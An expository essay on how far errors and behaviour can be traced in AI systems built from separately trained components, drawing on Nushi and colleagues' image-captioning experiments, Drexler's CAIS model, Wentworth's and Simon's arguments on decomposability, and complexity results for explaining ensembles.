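# Combining narrowly trained neural networks into a general system: what can still be traced

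## The question and the terms it needs

Many AI systems combine several separately trained programs, each with one job, to do something none of them can do alone. When such a system gives a wrong answer, the cause may be one of the parts, the connection between them, or how one part processes another's errors. How much of the cause a person can trace depends heavily on how the builders joined the parts. The word "traceable" has at least four meanings in this context, and a system can be traceable in one sense but not in another.

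One small example is a program that writes captions for photographs, which Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) studied in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*. It was already in practical use and had three parts. A visual detector takes the photograph and returns a list of words, each with a score, from the 1,000 most common words in its training captions. A language model receives that list but not the photograph, and returns the 500 most likely captions. A reranker then compares those captions with the photograph and outputs the best match. The builders trained each part separately on the same public collection of captioned images. The detector and the reranker are neural networks, while the language model is an older kind of statistical model.

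The system captioned one photograph with a sentence that mentioned a blender, although the photograph didn't show one. The detector had listed "blender" with a low score of 0.57, the language model had built an implausible sentence around the word, and the reranker had picked that sentence despite the low score. Nushi and colleagues concluded that nobody could separate the three contributions to the mistake. This condition is called *entanglement*, which means that the quality of one part's work depends on the errors and tendencies of another.

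### Networks, components and interfaces

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called *weights*. A photograph enters as a list x of its pixels' brightness values. A typical layer multiplies x by a table of weights W, adds a second set of adjustable numbers b, and replaces anything negative with zero, which gives a new list h = max(0, Wx + b). The next layer does the same to h, and so on until the last layer, whose numbers the program uses as scores for words. To set the weights, a training program compares the network's output with the desired one, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over a great many examples.

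Nobody writes down a rule for recognising blenders. If training has produced something like one, it is spread across many weights, each of which also contributes to the scores for toasters and cats. A person can print out every weight and intermediate number, and so have a complete record of the calculation, but still not find a readable reason for the result. Drexler (2019) wrote in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, "Opacity is the norm, and interpretability is the exception." Researchers have worked on the problem since, but heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, still lists insufficient research into how models function among the obstacles to managing their risks.

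A *component* is a trained network that does one job inside a larger system. The captioner's language model counts as one here. A *composite system* is several components together with whatever connects them and chooses between them. An *interface* is what one component passes to another. People can read some interfaces, such as labels, sentences and data records. Others are vectors of activations, which are lists of internal numbers, like h above, passed on without being translated into words. Both interfaces in the captioner are readable, so anyone can look at the detector's list and strike out "blender".

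*Narrow competence* is success confined to one task or a small family of tasks. *General competence* is success across a wide range of tasks, including some for which nobody prepared the system. These are working definitions, and exact ones come later. They leave open what counts as one task and how wide the range has to be, and neither question has an agreed answer. In an abstract reprinted in *The intelligent AI-based instruments of the future* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues complain that people arguing about artificial general intelligence often don't agree on what it is, and ask whether humans, the usual yardstick, are truly general themselves. Under the working definitions, all three parts of the captioner are narrow and so is the whole, so joining components does not by itself produce breadth.

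### Four senses of traceable

*Provenance* means that a person can tell from the record which component produced which output from which input. The captioner has provenance if somebody keeps logs of the word list, the 500 sentences and the final choice. Provenance did not settle which component was to blame in the blender case, so it can be complete even when the next sense is missing.

*Fault attribution* means that a person can say which component's correction would have prevented the failure. The captioner computes c = R(x, L(D(x))), where x is the photograph, D the detector, L the language model, R the reranker and c the caption. To test the detector, a person replaces D(x) with a corrected word list w, computes R(x, L(w)), and checks whether the new caption is acceptable. Nushi and colleagues paid online workers to correct a component's output, ran the rest of the system on the corrected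 version, and had workers rate the result. The benefit varied greatly from one component to another. The procedure finds corrections that would have been sufficient, but there may be several, or none that works alone. Two entangled components may need correcting together before the caption improves, so a full search has to cover every combination of components, and three components have seven combinations.

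Correcting an output also requires a standard of correctness. A *specification* is a statement that settles, for any input, whether a component's output is correct. A sorting program has one. The detector has none, since no statement fixes which objects in a photograph deserve a mention, so Nushi and colleagues used majority votes among the workers instead. Their method also works only if people can understand what passes between the components. Even when it works, it does not explain how a component produced its output. If removing "blender" from the list gives a good caption, we know that a better detector would have prevented the error, but not why the detector's weights gave "blender" a score of 0.57.

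That missing piece is a *mechanistic explanation*, an account of how a component computed its output. The captioner's language model comes closest to having one because it is a maximum-entropy model, not a neural network. It makes the probability of each candidate word proportional to exp(λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + …), where each f records whether some feature is present (a particular preceding word, say) and each λ is that feature's weight. A patient reader could list the features and weights that made the blender sentence likely. This case is the reverse of the previous one, because it has a mechanistic explanation but no fault attribution. The reranker had 499 other sentences to pick from, so the list would not establish that the language model was at fault.

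A *behavioural bound* is a limit on a system's behaviour that holds even for inputs nobody has tested. For example, the detector will return only words from its 1,000-word vocabulary, whatever photograph it receives. One can be sure of this without knowing how the network computes its scores. The bound is loose because it allows every wrong word in the vocabulary. It also applies only to the word list, so the caption would need a separate bound.

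Drexler argued that a system's wiring also limits the information in each component's outputs. Information absent from a component's inputs, both in training and in use, will be absent from its outputs, except for what the component can infer. No component can pass on information it does not have, however it encodes its messages. The captioner's language model never receives the photograph, so if the detector leaves something off its list, the 500 sentences can include it only as a guess from the words on the list. Drexler also claimed that competences remote from a network's task, such as theorem proving in a vision system, will be reliably absent. This second claim is a forecast of what training produces, and it has held up less well than the claim about information, which is nearly a matter of logic.

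### Why people build composites

One reason to combine small models is that they take less computation per weight to train. According to Drexler's *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), the computation needed to train a language model grows roughly with the number of its weights multiplied by the amount of training text, and the best amount of text grows in proportion to the number of weights. Training computation therefore rises with the square of the model's size. The computation needed to train one model with 500 billion weights could instead train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 models with 5 billion each, and the 10,000 small models would have 100 times as many weights in total.

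This arithmetic covers only computation, as Drexler says. Somebody also has to decide where to specialise, collect the data, check the results and get the specialists to work together, and he grants that this extra work has made one big general model the easiest option. Counting weights also overstates the specialists' advantage, because ten thousand models trained from scratch would each have to learn English, and much of the extra capacity would hold the same things. Adapting copies of an existing general model (fine-tuning) avoids some of this repeated learning, but the specialists are then no longer independent of the model they came from.

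Composites are also easier to maintain, because a team can update one specialist without retraining everything else. Models from different groups can check one another, and people can use what already exists. Drexler's example is Biomni, from a group at Stanford, in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. He expects defined interfaces to make such systems easier to monitor and constrain than a single large network. But he adds that new combinations bring new risks, and that a model specialised in coordination could direct enormous resources while having little ability of its own.

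It is harder to say how common composites have become. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler calls them dominant, but he supports this with a weaker claim from Berkeley AI Research, which said in February 2024 that leading results came *increasingly* from systems with several components.

### General intelligence as a collection of services

Drexler's 2019 report is the fullest case for expecting general competence from narrow parts. Drexler was objecting to studies of superintelligence, which had mostly imagined a single rational agent pursuing its goals, an abstraction that began as an idealised human decision-maker. He proposed starting with tasks instead. A *service*, in his usage, is a task performed for a client, which may be a person or another program. Translation is a service, and so is the image recognition that a self-driving car's planning software relies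 on. As in ordinary software, higher-level services work by calling lower-level ones.

In the model Drexler called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a system can be generally intelligent without any single part being general. General intelligence is an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. In a machine that people build for use, a capability is a service it could provide, so general intelligence is the ability to provide new services. Providing new services is itself a service, and it divides into narrower jobs: interpreting the request, suggesting a design, building and testing the result, monitoring it in use, and upgrading it.

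The system needs a way to send each task to the right service, and Drexler suggested a technique already widespread in machine learning. The system represents every task and service as a vector, and training places each service close to the tasks it does well. For a task with vector q, the system computes the cosine similarity q·k / (|q||k|) to each service's vector k and calls the service with the highest similarity. Each service therefore covers a region of the task space, and broader services cover larger regions. If no service covers a task, a slower service trains a new network for it, with an even slower service that does AI research as a further fallback. Drexler offered this as a plausible mechanism. His working examples, such as matching shoppers to products or sentence fragments to small sub-networks, are fairly different from matching an unfamiliar problem to a competent service.

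The proposal also separates development from use. A deployed translation service takes in text and produces text, and it does not need the machinery that built it. It can draw on deep knowledge of history or chemistry, which improves the translation without broadening the task. Because the product stays fixed once built, its developers can test it at length before release.

For traceability, CAIS offers provenance and behavioural bounds. It does not rely on mechanistic explanation, because Drexler thought it unwise to assume that the inside of a network would ever be readable. He relied instead on controlling what enters and leaves the network. He argued that packing a complicated task into one network reproduces the division of labour inside the network but hides it from view. He acknowledged that stable, well-tested components might combine into configurations that behave badly in unexpected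 ways, and bounds on the individual components would not be enough in those cases.

The report came out a month before GPT-2, the first of OpenAI's language models to attract wide notice, and in 2023 Drexler went back over it section by section. He judged that the abstract model still fitted events quite well, although the technology had gone somewhere he had not anticipated. He had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services. What arrived was one kind of network that translates, summarises, answers medical questions and writes code. This told against his earlier argument that a single general system would have to hide an implausible amount of complexity, and he conceded that the argument was significantly weaker, if not refuted. General agents also looked easier to build directly than he had supposed. He still knew of no persuasive case that they would be more valuable or safer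 than organised collections of task-focused models, and he drew a new point in favour of the collections, which is that a general model is easy to adapt to a narrow role. (Others have pressed the gap harder: *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* faults the report for neglecting such broadly trained, adaptable models.)

A translator trained only to translate is limited partly by what it never learned, but one made from a general language model may well still be able to write code. Any restriction to translation then has to come from its instructions, its further training or the limits on what it can access.

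By 2025 Drexler was describing generality as another specialised role, that of the large model that coordinates the rest. He also expected components to exchange vectors instead of text, because text limits how much two networks can convey to each other. This is in tension with his hope that composites will be easier to inspect. A log of vectors preserves provenance, but no paid worker can read and correct several thousand numbers, so the kind of fault attribution that Nushi and colleagues practised would no longer work.

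### Ways of joining networks

How much can be traced therefore depends largely on how the networks are joined. In a *pipeline*, builders train each network separately and feed the output of one to the next, as in the captioner. In *joint training*, they connect the networks and train them as one, sending corrections for errors in the final output back through every interface. The meaning of the messages at an interface may then slowly change, which is known as *drift*. *Merging* combines the networks' weights into a single network, in the simplest case by averaging the corresponding weights of two networks of the same shape. A model with *routed experts* contains many sub-networks and a *router*, a learned part that selects a few of them for each piece of input. In the loosest arrangement, *conversing agents*, language models send one another messages, often under an *orchestrator*, a model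 that plans the task, calls the other components and combines their results. A merged network has no interface left to log, whereas conversing agents can leave a long transcript in plain sentences, though it may not accurately reflect the computation behind it.

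## Whether understanding the parts gives understanding of the whole

The captioner gives some reason to doubt the common hope that people can understand a composite by studying its components one at a time and combining the findings. Nobody could divide the blame for the blender caption among the captioner's three components. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued more generally against relying on this hope, using an example whose parts are much simpler than neural networks.

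### Transistors and trained networks

Wentworth starts with the transistor, an electronic switch. A high voltage at one terminal, the gate, lets current flow between two others, and a low voltage stops it (some types work the other way round). Someone designing basic digital circuits needs to know little more about transistors than this.

His next premise is that he knows how to connect the pieces: how to wire transistors into a processor and memory, write machine code for that processor, write a compiler that turns Python into that code, and program and train a neural network in Python from scratch. His last premise is that he still doesn't really understand what goes on inside the trained network. Wentworth concludes that interpretability is not composable, meaning that a person can understand every piece, and how the pieces connect, without understanding the whole.

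He refutes the claim that, for every system, anyone who understands the parts and their connections understands the system. One counterexample is enough to refute it, and he has one. But understanding the parts sometimes does give understanding of the whole. A pocket calculator contains the same kind of transistors, and its designers can explain any sum it computes. His argument also doesn't rule out that somebody will one day understand trained networks by another route.

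One could object that Wentworth doesn't fully know the connections, because what a trained network does depends on its weights, and he knows only the general scheme by which one layer feeds the next. But he could print out every weight and still not understand the network, so the objection doesn't save the universal claim. It does show that understanding ran out where the numbers were set by a training program instead of by people. In the captioner, people chose the connections between components, and training set most of what is inside them. The argument therefore seems stronger against explaining a network neuron by neuron than against explaining a pipeline step by step.

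Wentworth criticises proposals to divide the work very finely. One would have thousands of researchers each interpret one small circuit of a network. Another, *factored cognition*, would split a problem into tiny tasks and give each to a weak system that a person can supervise. The smaller the pieces, the more of the difficulty lies in combining them. Somebody could watch every logic gate of a computer while a malicious program runs, confirm that each gate worked correctly, and prevent none of the harm. That person would have perfect provenance and a mechanistic explanation of every gate, but no behavioural bound on the program.

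The same reasoning applies to goals. Transistors have no goals, but if an AI agent can run on a computer, then parts without goals can make up something that has them. Similarly, every service in one of Drexler's collections could be a plain tool without the collection being one. Wentworth is a little more hopeful about combining well-behaved agents. If they are capable enough to predict what the whole organisation will do, they can each choose actions that keep it well behaved. People in large organisations usually can't predict this, and neither could the weak systems that factored cognition would use.

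### Large systems that people do understand

One commenter replied that supporters of factored cognition already accept that understandable pieces don't automatically make an understandable whole, but think builders can choose to combine the pieces so that they do. The commenter's examples were semiconductor factories with billions of components, military operations involving millions of people, and the Linux operating system's kernel, with tens of millions of lines of code. On this view, the remaining work is more engineering than research, and the real danger is that an equally powerful system that nobody understands might be much easier to build.

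Another commenter doubted that people understand these examples so well, because they have only high-level accounts of them, which aren't good enough for solid guarantees. High-level accounts are also easy to give. For example, "it learns" is true of every neural network but doesn't help us decide whether one is safe.

The two commenters partly mean different things by "traceable". Linux does well on fault attribution, because a developer can often trace a crash to a few lines, change them and run the program again. It does worse on behavioural bounds, and developers still find security holes in code that anyone can read. People also wrote the kernel for other people to read, with agreements about what each module accepts and returns, which is an advantage no trained network has.

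In a further exchange about those agreements, one participant suggested that a system built from well-behaved components is more likely to be well behaved when it has few components or good interfaces between them. On this view, anyone who hopes to solve large problems by having many people or models exchange written messages is betting that natural language is a good interface. Wentworth answered that it had never occurred to him that someone might believe this, because natural language seemed to him so obviously leaky and lossy. The reply was that language loses detail because the channel is narrow, and that useful abstractions also lose detail.

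Wentworth thinks communication rarely fails because two people mean different things by a word such as "tree". Much more often, someone cannot express what they want, as when a client fails to explain an order to a seller. A specification is missing there, as it is with the captioner's detector, and a richer vocabulary would not supply one.

### When parts can be studied separately

The economist Herbert Simon (1962) had already accepted something close to Wentworth's conclusion in *The Architecture of Complexity*. He wrote that inferring the properties of a whole complex system is not trivial, even given the properties of its parts and the laws of their interaction. The inference becomes manageable, he argued, when the system has *near-decomposability*, meaning that the links within its subsystems are strong and the links between them are weak but not negligible. Each subsystem then behaves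 almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only through aggregates, such as averages.

Simon's example was a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at very different temperatures, those in the same room even out within hours, but the rooms take days to reach a common temperature. Once the cubicles within each room reach the same temperature, one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures throughout the building.

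A version with four cubicles shows how the property fails. Cubicles 1 and 2 are in one room, and 3 and 4 are in another. Let xᵢ be the temperature of cubicle i, and let rᵢⱼ be the strength of the link between cubicles i and j, so that dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ), with time in hours. The links have strength 1 inside a room and 0.01 between rooms:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
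| **2** | 1 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **3** | 0.01 | 0.01 | – | 1 |
| **4** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

The weak link has strength ε. Subtracting the equation for x₂ from the one for x₁ shows that the difference between two cubicles in the same room shrinks at the rate 2 + 2ε. Averaging over each room before subtracting shows that the difference between the rooms shrinks at the rate 4ε. With ε = 0.01, these rates are 2.02 and 0.04 per hour, so differences within a room shrink about fifty times as fast as differences between rooms.

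Suppose the first room starts with cubicles at 30 and 20 degrees, and the second with cubicles at 15 and 5. Someone who studies only the first room will predict that its average stays at 25 degrees forever. The next table compares that prediction with the room's true average after two hours, for increasingly strong links between the rooms.

| Link between rooms (ε) | Rate inside a room | Rate between rooms | True average, first room | Error of the prediction |
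|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.02 | 0.04 | 24.4° | 0.6° |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 20.9° | 4.1° |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 17.5° | 7.5° |

At ε = 0.1, the cubicles within each room still settle first, so one thermometer per room is still enough, but nobody can predict one room's temperature while ignoring the other room. At ε = 1, the rooms no longer behave as separate units. Even with the weakest link in the table, a prediction that ignores the other room is off by 6.4 degrees after two days. How far a part can be treated on its own therefore depends on how much error one accepts and how far ahead one predicts.

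Applying this to a composite requires measuring how strongly its components are linked. It is better to measure this by how much one component's output changes when somebody alters another's than by the size of the messages between them. The captioner's components pass very little to each other, yet a single low-scoring word was enough to produce a caption about a blender. Measured by changes in output, entanglement means strong links between the blocks.

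Heat flow is also unusual in being linear, so doubling a temperature difference doubles the flow. A reranker that selects one sentence out of 500 is not linear, because a small change in a score may have no effect or may replace the whole caption. *Simon on complexity* (2013), an essay on Simon's later work, identifies this kind of non-linearity as a problem for near-decomposability. A link that looked weak on every input tested may be strong on a new one.

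Simon thought that only a tiny fraction of conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but that nature is full of them. He explained why with two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who build watches of 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by customers' phone calls. Hora builds stable units of ten parts and joins those into larger units, but Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added, Tempus finishes fewer than 50 of every million watches he starts. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. The complex things that have had time to appear are therefore those that grew out of stable units.

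Simon's watchmaker parable fits a pipeline of separately trained components, which is assembled from finished parts as Hora's watches were. It gives no reason to expect separable parts inside a network whose weights are all adjusted together during training. Simon conceded that if important complex systems lack separable parts, we may be largely unable to understand them, because following all their interactions would exceed our memory and ability to compute.

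### Looking for separable parts inside a network

Whether trained networks have such parts is partly an empirical question. The obvious candidates are the units in a network's design, namely single neurons, layers, and attention heads, which control how much each position in a text draws on the others. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on how networks work internally, reports that networks do not naturally divide into these units. Attention patterns, for instance, can often mislead researchers.

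There is still a theoretical argument that training favours some separation between parts. Many changes to a network's weights barely affect its error, and training tends to end up where there are many such harmless changes. If two groups of weights don't interact, harmless changes to one don't interfere with harmless changes to the other. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) concludes that training is biased towards networks made of weakly interacting modules. It adds that the argument could fail if real networks have no modular solution with low error, and it does not predict that any particular network is modular.

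Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, proposed a test for whether a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, can be split into parts. Earlier attempts to split classifiers had mostly checked whether the pieces together kept the original's accuracy on a benchmark. Lee and colleagues considered this too weak, because two models can be equally accurate and still classify borderline cases differently. Their test requires the recombined pieces to give the same answer as the original network on nearly all inputs near the *decision boundary*, where a tiny change to the input can change the category. The pieces must also overlap little, and each must be clearly smaller than the original, since otherwise two full copies of the network would pass.

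Their software applies the criterion by searching for inputs on which the leading categories have nearly equal scores. Language transformers, which underlie current language models, mostly met the criterion on classification tasks, but vision networks often failed it. Programs that check a network's behaviour by formal proof worked better on the pieces of a successfully split network than on the whole.

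These results concern classification, so they don't establish that a model writing free text could be split into separate networks as well. Near-decomposability allows the smaller networks left by a successful split to be studied separately, but they still need to be explained.

### What a vote does to an explanation

In Wentworth's example, the parts are easy to understand and the whole is hard, but the example doesn't measure the difference. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) measures it for ensembles, a simple kind of composite in which several models receive the same input and vote on the answer. The measure is the computing time that an explanation requires, so a model counts as interpretable if a program can find explanations of its decisions efficiently.

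Their main type of explanation is the *sufficient reason*. Take a model f, an input x with n yes-or-no features, and a set S of those features. S is a sufficient reason for the decision f(x) if fixing the features in S at their values in x keeps the decision the same, whatever values the other features take. Suppose a bank's model approves a loan exactly when an applicant has at least two of three things: a job, savings and a guarantor. For an applicant who has all three, the job and the savings together are a sufficient reason, because the model would then approve the loan with or without a guarantor. The job alone is not a sufficient reason, because the model would refuse an applicant who had only a job.

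A sufficient reason is a behavioural bound around a single decision. The decision stays the same for every input that shares the fixed features, including inputs nobody has tested. People usually want the smallest sufficient reason because it is the easiest to read.

Another kind of explanation is a *contrastive reason*, a set of features whose change could reverse the decision. The smallest one for this applicant has two features. When some features are fixed, the *completion count* is the share of possible values for the remaining features that leave the decision unchanged. With only the job fixed, it is three quarters. *Shapley values* divide the credit for a decision among the features by averaging how much adding each one changes the expected output, over every order of adding them. If each feature is equally likely to be present or absent, each of the applicant's three features gets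 1/6.

Bassan and colleagues compared single decision trees and linear models with ensembles of each. A *decision tree* tests one feature at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the decision. A *linear model* multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs yes if the total reaches a threshold. In the table, "fast" means that computing time grows only as a fixed power of the model's size. For problems marked NP-complete or coNP-complete, every known method takes time that grows exponentially in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe this is unavoidable. Problems marked Σ₂ᵖ are believed to be harder, and those marked #P, which involve counting solutions, harder still.

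| What one asks about a decision | One tree | Ensemble of trees | One linear model | Ensemble of linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | fast | coNP-complete | fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest contrastive reason? | fast | NP-complete | fast | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
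| What is the completion count? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| What are the Shapley values? | fast | #P-hard | #P-complete | #P-hard |

Explaining the outcome of a vote among models becomes intractable, although anybody can count the votes, and even when the models are of a kind that people usually regard as transparent. Shrinking the models doesn't help, because the problem stays hard when each has some small fixed size and only their number grows.

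A single decision tree's path to a decision can be followed in seconds, but finding the smallest sufficient reason for that decision is NP-complete. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025), which covers models from single trees to ensembles, likewise warns that models designed to be interpretable can take exponential time to explain.

### Two linear models and a few trees

Trees and linear models behave very differently when the number of members is small. A tree with m leaves divides all possible inputs into m regions and gives a single answer in each. With k trees, a program can check all mᵏ ways of choosing one leaf from each tree, discarding combinations whose conditions contradict one another or the features in S. If any remaining combination produces a different vote, S is not a sufficient reason. Three trees with 100 leaves each give a million combinations, which a computer can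 check easily, but fifty such trees give 10¹⁰⁰, which is too many to check.

For a fixed number of trees, the computing time therefore grows only polynomially with their size. Bassan and colleagues obtained results of this kind for every question in the table except finding the smallest sufficient reason. A weaker version of that question, finding a sufficient reason from which no feature can be dropped, is also feasible. They advise anyone who cares about explanations to use a few deep trees rather than many shallow ones.

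A single linear model is easy for another reason, namely that each feature moves the total by an amount that does not depend on the other features. To test whether a set S of features is sufficient, one gives each remaining feature the value that pushes the total furthest towards the opposite decision, and checks whether the decision changes. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) describes how to find the smallest sufficient reason for such models by ranking the features by how far changing each could move the prediction, then adding them to S in that order until the rest can no longer reverse the decision.

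This method fails with two linear models because the change that lowers one total may raise the other, so there is no longer a single worst case to test. The intuition behind the hardness result is that two thresholds can pick out a single exact total, whereas one can only separate large totals from small ones. Hitting an exact total is known to be computationally hard.

The proof starts from the *subset-sum problem*, which is to decide whether some of the positive whole numbers z₁, …, zₙ add up to exactly a target T. Let feature xᵢ be 1 if zᵢ is selected and 0 otherwise, and let s be the total z₁x₁ + … + zₙxₙ. Bassan and colleagues build two linear models. The first outputs yes when T − ½ − s ≥ 0, which for whole numbers means that s is below T. The second outputs yes when s − T − ½ ≥ 0, which means that s is above T. The ensemble takes a vote and counts a tie as a yes. It therefore outputs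 yes whenever s differs from T, because exactly one model outputs yes, and no when s = T, because both models output no.

When every feature is 0, the total is 0, which is below T, so the ensemble answers yes. The empty set is a sufficient reason for that answer if the ensemble answers yes whatever the features are, which means that no selection of the numbers adds up to T. A fast way of checking sufficient reasons would therefore solve the subset-sum problem fast. With the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 10, no selection works, so the empty set is sufficient. With a target of 11, selecting 3 and 8 makes the ensemble answer no, so the empty set is not sufficient. The number of possible selections doubles with each added number, from eight for three numbers to more than 10¹⁸ for sixty.

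The result does not depend on the tie rule. If a tie counted as no, one model could answer yes when s is at least T and another when s is at most T, so the ensemble would answer yes only at s = T. Bassan and colleagues needed five linear models to show that finding the smallest sufficient reason reaches the harder class Σ₂ᵖ.

### How far these results reach

Hardness here means that no method is fast in the worst case, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The result does not show how often real ensembles are difficult. The proof uses two linear models with weights chosen to encode a puzzle. Subset-sum is also hard only when the numbers are very large. When they are small, a program can solve it quickly by keeping a table of reachable totals. For two linear models with small whole-number weights, it can keep a table of pairs of totals. Several research groups already use general-purpose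 logic solvers on explanation problems for tree ensembles. These solvers can take exponential time, but may not in a given case.

The results also concern ensembles whose models vote on an answer. Bassan and colleagues include weighted votes, and they extend the hardness results to ensembles in which another trained model combines the answers, provided that model can compute a majority. The captioner does not combine answers in any of these ways, because its components work one after another on different inputs.

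All five explanations relate input features to a decision, but none describes how the weights produced it. A program might return a sufficient reason in a second without making the mechanism any clearer. It might also return a reason with 400 features, which would count as easy to find in this theory but would be useless to a loan applicant.

The most important limit for composites of neural networks is that the gap in difficulty between explaining one model and explaining many disappears. Bassan and colleagues proved that no type of explanation falls into an easier complexity class for single neural networks than for ensembles of them. A program can quickly turn an ensemble into one larger network that gives the same answers, by placing the networks side by side and adding a final layer that takes the vote. Any fast method for explaining single networks would therefore explain the ensemble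 too.

No such method is in sight, because explaining even one network is hard. Checking a proposed sufficient reason for a single network is coNP-complete. Finding the smallest is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, a result that *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) attributes to work from 2020. Combining decision trees or linear models by vote makes them harder to explain in complexity-theoretic terms, but neural networks are already hard to explain individually.

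The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer either one large network or several small ones. It compares broad classes of difficulty and does not account for differences of size within a class, which can determine whether a calculation finishes. If checking an explanation means trying every setting of the free features, 20 features require about a million trials and 40 require about a trillion. If a composite has readable interfaces, explanations can be checked one small component at a time, but the results apply to the whole only to the extent that the links between components are weak.

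## Pipelines of separately trained networks

Pipelines are the easiest composites in which to measure how strongly components are linked. Each network is trained separately, so a researcher can record what one network passes to the next, change it, rerun the rest of the system and see how the output changes. Nushi and colleagues did this systematically for an image-captioning pipeline. Its technology is now old, and a single model can caption a photograph, but the experiment would work on any pipeline with readable interfaces.

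### The blender and the teddy bear

*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) uses the captioner's faulty caption, "A blender sitting on top of a cake", to explain why learned components combine badly. The detector's list had supplied "blender", "on" and "cake". The language model sends the reranker 500 sentences, each with a likelihood, and the paper reports that this one ranked 108th by likelihood. The reranker put it first, using several criteria that include how well a vector computed from the sentence matches one computed from the photograph.

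Each component's output is partly defensible. The detector had marked the word as doubtful. The language model received a word that should not have been on the list, although a "sitting" blender is an odd phrase whatever the input. The reranker had no particularly good sentence to choose from among its leading candidates.

A second photograph shows a keyboard and a teddy bear wearing glasses. The detector wrongly listed a computer as well, and the system's caption was "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". The next table shows the detector's list before and after a correction.

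| Word | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| teddy | 0.92 | 1.0 |
| computer | 0.91 | removed |
| bear | 0.90 | 1.0 |
| wearing | 0.87 | 1.0 |
| keyboard | 0.84 | 1.0 |
| glasses | 0.63 | 1.0 |

With the corrected list, the system produced a caption about a person in glasses holding a teddy bear, although there is no person in the photograph. This is probably because the higher score for "glasses" favoured sentences containing the word. The training captions describe people wearing glasses but hardly ever teddy bears wearing them, so the language model added a person.

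Nushi and colleagues call this *non-monotonic error*: a better component can make the whole system worse. It can also arise when builders have tuned a later component to make up for an earlier one's mistakes. Someone whose bathroom scale reads two kilos too high may learn to subtract two, and will then get the wrong weight once somebody repairs the scale. Finding the component that made a mistake therefore doesn't always identify the one whose correction would help. The detector was wrong about the computer, but correcting its list produced a worse caption.

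### Measuring what a correction is worth

Nushi and colleagues drew 1,000 photographs at random from the captioned collection and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Five workers rated each caption from 1 to 5, and a caption counted as satisfactory if most of them gave it a 4 or 5. Other workers then corrected the components' outputs:

- For the detector, they saw the photograph and the word list, and added or removed objects and activities.
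- For the language model, they marked sentences that described unlikely situations or read badly, and the program deleted these. They didn't see the photograph, because the language model doesn't receive it either.
- For the reranker, they saw the photograph with its ten highest-ranked captions in random order and picked up to three. The caption with the most votes became the output.

The team corrected all three components, from first to last, so that each later correction started from inputs that people had already improved.

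| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

The system's designers had expected improvements to the detector to matter more than improvements to the reranker, and they were wrong.

The three separate gains add up to 27.5 points and the joint gain is 29.1, so on average the benefits of correcting the components nearly add up, even though single captions such as the teddy bear's behave quite differently. This near match is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because two opposite effects can offset each other. A photograph that either of two corrections would repair counts twice in the separate gains and once in the joint gain, while one that needs both corrections counts only in the joint gain. Leaving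 aside captions that a correction spoils, the surplus of 1.6 points, or 16 photographs, is the number of photographs that need several corrections minus the number of double counts. There could be 16 such photographs and no double counts, or 166 and 150. Results for correcting each pair of components would help to distinguish these cases, but the published results cover only single components and all three together.

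Some entanglement does show up in the averages. Correcting only the objects on the detector's list raised the share of satisfactory captions to 69.1%. Correcting only the activities lowered the share slightly, to 57.1%, and correcting the activities as well as the objects lowered it from 69.1% to 68.0%. These two drops amount to seven and eleven photographs, so chance may explain them. But they fit individual cases in which Nushi and colleagues saw the language model build phrases such as "A woman holding an office" from correct activities.

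The ranking of components also depends on what workers were allowed to correct in each one. The reranker comes last, so no later component could spoil its corrected output, and the workers who corrected it directly chose the caption that other workers would rate. For 19.2% of the photographs, though, most workers found no suitable caption among the ten, and no reranker could have fixed those. The language model's small gain comes from a much weaker kind of correction, since workers could delete its bad sentences but not write better ones. For one photograph, both the original and the corrected word lists included "horse", yet no sentence described the scene because the language model gave such a scene a low probability. A better language model might have helped a great deal there. Nushi and colleagues concluded that a better detector would also need a better language model. Their figures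 therefore measure the value of particular corrections, not how much each component contributed to the system's errors.

The full set of corrections and ratings cost $1,850, including $900 for the language model. Nushi and colleagues were working on error diagnosis. They credit Sculley and colleagues with identifying it as a critical task, particularly for systems built from several components, in *Hidden technical debt in machine learning systems* (2015), a review of the difficulties of maintaining machine learning in real use.

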